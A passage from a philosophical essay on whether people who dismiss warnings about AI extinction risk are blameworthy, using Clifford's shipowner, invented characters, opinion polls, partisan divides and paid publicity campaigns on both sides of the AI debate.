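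Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in that story, but one in 90 is a much larger chance than the one it describes. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that in any one year, and the warning about AI comes from leading researchers, not from a stranger in the street. The objection would be good if Dale's figure were one in a billion. It also works against anyone who thinks the size of the disaster settles the matter by itself, because a cautious policy can do harm too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* warns that AI safety scepticism could be catastrophic, just as doubts about climate science have delayed action, but also that undue alarm could mean missed opportunities.

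### The shipowner and the surveyors

We can change Clifford's story of the shipowner to fit a case where the experts disagree. The owner asks ten surveyors how likely the ship is to sink on the voyage. Nine put the chance at one in a thousand, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. None of them has seen the hull below the waterline. An inspection in dry dock would probably settle the disagreement, but it costs money, so he sends the ship out without one.

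This owner, unlike Clifford's, has a reasonable belief. If he trusts the surveyors equally, he should put the chance of sinking at about 1.1%, so he is entitled to think the ship will probably arrive. But he has 300 emigrants on board, and he could have found out who was right. Nobody would blame a second owner who heard the same surveyors, formed the same belief and paid for the inspection. The first owner is therefore at fault for sailing without the inspection, not for the belief they share.

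Clifford would object that we can't separate the two, because people act on what they believe. He is right about beliefs held with certainty. If the first owner had talked himself from "probably safe" into "certainly safe", his certainty would have led him to send the ship out without inspecting it. But an owner who thinks the ship is only probably safe still has a reason to check. Torcello's reading of the original story supports this, since he says inspecting and strengthening the ship might have spared its owner both the disaster and the guilt.

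The people most like the shipowner are the heads of AI companies and the officials who could order them to stop. They have some better excuses than he does. He could have had his ship inspected, but no comparable inspection exists for AI. The nearest substitute is to test each system before building a stronger one and to pay for better tests. Company heads could also say that if they wait, a rival will expose the same people to a more dangerous system. If that is true, waiting alone will do less good, but it doesn't excuse them from asking the rival to wait too, or from telling the public about the experts' warnings.

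If the ship is carrying medicine to a port with an epidemic, a delay will cost lives, and the owner has to weigh those lives against the risk of sailing. A week in dry dock would be easy to justify, but ten years might not be. People who expect AI to cure diseases think that we are in this situation. But someone who dismisses warnings about AI is in a worse position than the shipowner in one way, because the emigrants chose to sail, whereas nobody can opt out of the consequences if AI goes wrong.

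### What a private citizen has to find out

A private citizen has less control over AI than a shipowner has over his ship, but she can vote for officials who have the power to order inspections. Torcello and Vanderheiden would both ask her to inform herself, but she can't investigate every warning, and her vote has only a tiny chance of deciding what happens to AI.

Even so, she can't treat this warning like a doomsday cult's, because Bengio and Hinton are among the people giving it. So Montmarquet's criticism of people who refuse to reconsider a dangerous belief applies here. Someone who knows that such researchers are worried and refuses to think about the danger for even an hour is doing something wrong, though not terrible.

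The hour would be enough for most people, because inquiry achieves less here than it does with climate change or vaccines. A person who spends an evening reading about the climate will find that nearly all the experts agree, and that answers her question. If she reads about AI, she will find that they disagree, and she probably won't learn whether Bengio or LeCun is right by reading a hundred more papers. She can therefore stop sooner, once she knows the experts are divided, but she should hold her opinion with that in mind and look again from time to time, since AI changes much faster than the climate. Bregman describes sceptics who tried ChatGPT in 2023, watched it fumble and never went back. They may have been right about what they saw, but they can conclude little from it about AI in 2026.

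Someone hearing for the first time that AI might cause human extinction doesn't owe anyone a calm reaction. Wennerberg once asked at a book talk why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. According to *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development, most people first respond to the subject with ridicule, denial and disbelief. Laughing at a strange idea is hardly a considered opinion, but it becomes a fault if the person later learns who is worried and keeps laughing instead of asking why.

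People who write or broadcast about AI risk have a greater responsibility. Just as Torcello wants dissenting scientists to state the consensus, a columnist who dismisses the danger from AI should tell readers that some leading researchers take it seriously, and one who predicts extinction should tell them that others think it very unlikely. A columnist who leaves this out may lead readers to think the experts have settled the question, and so make them more certain than they should be.

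## Which excuses apply to people who dismiss AI risk

Nobody needs an excuse for doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe, since some leading experts doubt it too. But a person may need one for being certain that it won't, or for refusing to look into the danger when his decisions could affect other people. Defenders of climate deniers and vaccine refusers say that these people didn't know better, that they had reason to distrust their sources, that politics turned them against the messengers, or that someone deliberately misled them. People who dismiss warnings about AI can offer the same excuses, but some fit their case better than others.

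### An investor, a reader and someone who never asked

Irene sits on the board of a fund that is about to invest in an AI company. An adviser has sent her a report on the dangers of the company's next model. Like Strat, who wouldn't ask the climate scientist next door, she leaves the report unopened because it might persuade her to vote against a profitable deal.

Volitionists will blame Irene if she knew she ought to read the report. As a professional investor, she probably did know, but she may have thought she owed it only to her clients, whose money is at stake. In that case she knowingly neglected a duty to them, and it is unclear whether this makes her blameworthy for the danger to everyone else. Quality-of-will theorists can blame her either way, because she would rather put strangers at risk than find out how great the risk is.

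Irene avoided the report because she was afraid it would be convincing, though she might say that it couldn't have told her anything definite because experts disagree about AI. That disagreement is also a reason to read it. If everyone already agreed about the danger, a report on one model would add little, but since they don't, it may contain the best evidence anyone has about that model.

Ray believes the columnists and podcasters who call the warnings hype. He resembles Tex, except that Tex's beliefs about the climate come from people who haven't studied it, whereas one of Ray's podcasters may have got her doubts from LeCun. If so, Ray's opinion has as good a source as that of a worried person whose friends read Bengio. But LeCun's view may have changed in the retelling, since LeCun thinks a catastrophe extremely unlikely and Ray has come to believe that no serious researcher is worried.

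Volitionists excuse Ray, as they excuse Tex, because he sees nothing left to investigate. For quality-of-will theorists, the verdict depends on whether he would keep his opinion if he met strong evidence against it. Experts disagree about AI risk, and nobody can show him evidence of a coming catastrophe as strong as the evidence for global warming, so he might find all of it unconvincing and still care about getting the answer right. He may also care a good deal about other people, since many people who call the warnings hype worry about workers or AI weapons.

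Still, somebody could show Ray in five minutes that Bengio and Hinton are worried and work mainly outside the companies. Tex would have to abandon his family's sources, but Ray could keep his favourite podcasts and correct this one belief. If he learned who was giving the warnings and kept calling them all advertising, he would have a much worse excuse than Tex.

Nora, like Norm, has never thought about the subject. Volitionists excuse her. For quality-of-will theorists, it depends on whether she would have heeded a clear warning. If she had looked, she would have found only that experts disagree, whereas Norm would have found the truth. Her circumstances also help excuse her by Pongiglione's criteria. Few people can question an AI researcher as a parent can question a paediatrician, experts of equal standing contradict each other, and Nora's friends probably know no more than she does.

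People like Nora are probably becoming rarer. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some respondents may have first heard the idea from the pollster, but it was also in the news.

More commonly, people think the danger is real but put it aside. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list.

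If these voters meant what they told the pollster, they have less of an excuse than Ray, who thinks there is nothing to worry about. But the title of Jain's piece is too harsh. A voter who can't pay her rent may put the cost of living first without being indifferent to extinction. Others may think their votes wouldn't help, in which case their inaction looks more like Ineffectual-Norm's modesty than contempt. In another poll, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 39% of Americans said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

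### Distrust of the companies

Ray might say he dismisses the warnings because he distrusts the companies that issue them. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Some parents refuse vaccines because they distrust drug companies. Those companies say their products are safe, so doubting them makes the parents more cautious. Ray's distrust makes him less cautious, because the AI companies he distrusts say their product may be dangerous. But they also say that they test their models carefully and can keep them under control, and if Ray were consistent, he would doubt those reassurances too.

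Distrust of a speaker can justify ignoring his warning. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears the head of an AI company say that it is. If she thinks he would be equally likely to say this whether or not it was true, because it is good advertising, she should stay at 10%. If she thinks he would be three times as likely to say it if it were true, her odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%.

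A warning from someone who sells AI should reassure a listener only if she thinks he would be less likely to give it if the danger were real. This isn't absurd, since a company that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet, as cigarette makers did. If she starts out thinking the chance of danger is 10%, and thinks he would be half as likely to speak up if it were real, her estimate falls to about 5%. Even this very cynical listener still sees some risk, and her estimate should rise again when she hears the same warning from a professor with nothing to sell.

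Some statements by AI companies are also riskier to make than others. A chief executive who predicts that AI could one day be dangerous risks little and may impress investors, but OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack gave regulators and lawyers something to use against the company. Obsolete, a newsletter that is very critical of OpenAI, suggests that the company was fairly open about the attack because hiding it would have turned its own researchers against it, and they are hard to replace. If that is right, Ray can believe the admission without thinking well of the company. Distrust is a fair reason to discount the forecasts, but it makes admissions like this one more credible.

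Most people who distrust the companies don't reason as Ray does. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% of Americans distrusted the companies' leaders, and 27% did not say they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Even if that entire 27% distrusted the leaders, nearly two thirds of the people who distrust them would still be concerned. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

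Some distrustful parents deserve more sympathy because doctors have mocked them or treated them badly. This excuse doesn't easily apply to Ray. The people with the most serious grievances against AI companies include families who allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Such an experience would give someone good reason to think the companies careless, and therefore to worry more about AI risk, since careless companies are more likely to cause a disaster.

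### Whether opinions divide by party

Levy's excuse for many climate deniers depends on climate science having become associated with the left. If warnings about AI have also become associated with the left, some people who dismiss them have a similar excuse.

In 2025, opinion on AI had not split along party lines in the United States. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), based on a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults that October, calls AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". Pew also found the parties equally worried, according to Tech Brew (2025), although in 2021 and 2023 Republicans had been about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found only a small gap between the parties. By late September, Labow's poll of 2,140 adults and YouGov's *Many Americans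 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) both showed a wide gap.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| Pew, reported by Tech Brew, November 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
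| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The pollsters asked different questions, so the table makes the gap's growth look neater than it was. But two of the questions, on whether AI is moving too fast, are nearly the same. On those, the gap between the parties grew from 5 points in early summer to 22 in September, mostly because fewer Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Between the two polls, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Republicans may have followed him, though a change in wording or pollster could account for some of the difference.

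YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in a later poll, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. So conservatives who want AI to develop faster may be no less afraid of it than before, but more afraid of China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

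Opinions of AI companies have also split along party lines. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Fox News found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views in Britain also tend to see more benefit in AI. But people can like a technology, or the company that makes it, and still think the technology is dangerous.

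A person's opinion about AI risk is therefore a clue to his politics, but a much weaker one than his opinion about the climate. When Pew asked whether humans are the main cause of warming, the gap between the parties was 54 points, more than twice the largest gap in the table. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three quarters wanted strict rules or broad principles. Political figures haven't divided neatly by party either. Steve Bannon, who used to advise Trump, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders have endorsed the same declaration on AI policy.

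Even the industry's political spending doesn't follow party lines. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online ad campaigns for the 2026 midterm elections. One ad from these super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting MAGA, Trump's movement. Another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties.

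Politics is a weak excuse for dismissing AI risk at the moment. The mechanic in a conservative town might lose customers by talking about global warming, but he could tell them he was worried about AI and find that nearly half agreed. A progressive who calls the warnings hype has even less of an excuse, because most liberals are worried, though he may have adopted the opinion of a few writers on his side.

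### Paid campaigns

Ray may also have formed his opinion from messages that somebody paid for, since the debate about AI has its own epistemic pollution.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by Philip Dowdell, identified more than 80 influencers on the social network X who had probably taken money to share articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Their links passed through a tracking address that seems to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for clicks. The evidence of payment is circumstantial but fairly strong. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Only three of the articles urged caution about AI. Many promoted chip sales or accused AI companies of being "woke", so only some of the articles dealt with whether AI is dangerous.

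Obsolete describes two X accounts that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, connected to Build American AI, which campaigns for the AI industry. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of them, posted a picture of an assault rifle and predicted an AI apocalypse within a year. Levy's complaint about epistemic pollution applies to fake fanatics, who make a respectable worry look mad, as well as to fake experts, who make bad arguments look respectable.

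Obsolete also reports that Build American AI paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future, an allied super PAC, replied that a vendor appeared to have used the platform without the super PAC's knowledge, and that the super PAC had ended the arrangement. In February 2026 a reporter emailed one critic, the campaign group PauseAI, for its response to an article on "anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that the reporter didn't exist.

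OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI says he did so in a personal capacity, and that the company is not affiliated with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given neither group money. Obsolete doubts this, partly because Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied being a funder.

Groups that warn about AI pay people to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship that required online video makers to devote 60% of their work to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on such projects. Another, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science programme SciShow that had 1.8 million views. ControlAI's founder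 says the public knows far too little about the danger. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, says he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions and leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

Paying a presenter who keeps his own opinions is less deceptive than inventing a journalist, but money can still distort what people hear. Some donors on this side are also undisclosed. *The Influence Machine* reports that Public First Action, the main election spending group in favour of AI safety, passed at least $5.5 million from such donors to super PACs. Anthropic gave the group $20 million on condition that it didn't use the money to influence federal elections.

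Foreign governments may be involved too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the comments had much effect. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in making opposition to them look foreign, though it acknowledged that many Americans already had the same concern.

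Nobody has shown that any of these campaigns changed many people's minds. Fear of AI grew while the industry was spending heavily, so the campaigns probably explain little of the remaining dismissal. But they may excuse particular people, if Levy is right that it is reasonable to believe a claim one keeps hearing. If Ray saw six people he liked make fun of "doomers" in one week, he would naturally count six opinions. One firm might have arranged them all, but he could hardly have known that. A viewer who became sure of doom after watching six sponsored videos would have the same excuse.

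This excuse covers only people who don't know about the campaigns. Once Ray finds out that both sides pay for publicity, he has a reason to ignore the publicity and look at what researchers say. He can't dismiss the warnings because of the money behind them while ignoring the money behind his own opinion.

### If the experts came to agree

Suppose that within ten years nearly all AI researchers agreed, after open criticism, that the danger was serious. Ray could no longer trace his doubts to a leading expert, so he would be in Tex's position. He would still have an excuse until someone he had reason to trust told him about the consensus. By Vanderheiden's reasoning about the IPCC's first report, that consensus would bind officials who could order tests long before it bound Ray. Irene would lose no excuse, because the experts' disagreement never excused her.

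Politics could give Ray a new excuse at the same time. If fear of AI becomes a sign that someone is a liberal, many conservatives will see the new consensus as the other side's opinion, and Levy's defence will apply to them as well as it does to Dale. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Merve Hickok, who runs an AI policy non-profit and thinks money has already polarised the field, with policymakers either embracing AI safety or pushing back against it.

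If the experts instead came to agree that the danger is very small, people who are sure that AI will kill everyone would need an excuse. Those who had learned their fears from Bengio or Hinton would have a good one at first, but it would weaken, as Ray's would, if they heard about the new consensus and ignored it.

Experts may also agree too late to help anyone decide what to do. Better tests could settle the question, but a serious accident might settle it first. Waiting for experts to agree is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but it can be a bad rule for deciding whether to take precautions. For example, a shipowner's surveyors might not agree that his ship is unsafe until it is sinking, so he has reason to pay for an inspection before they agree.
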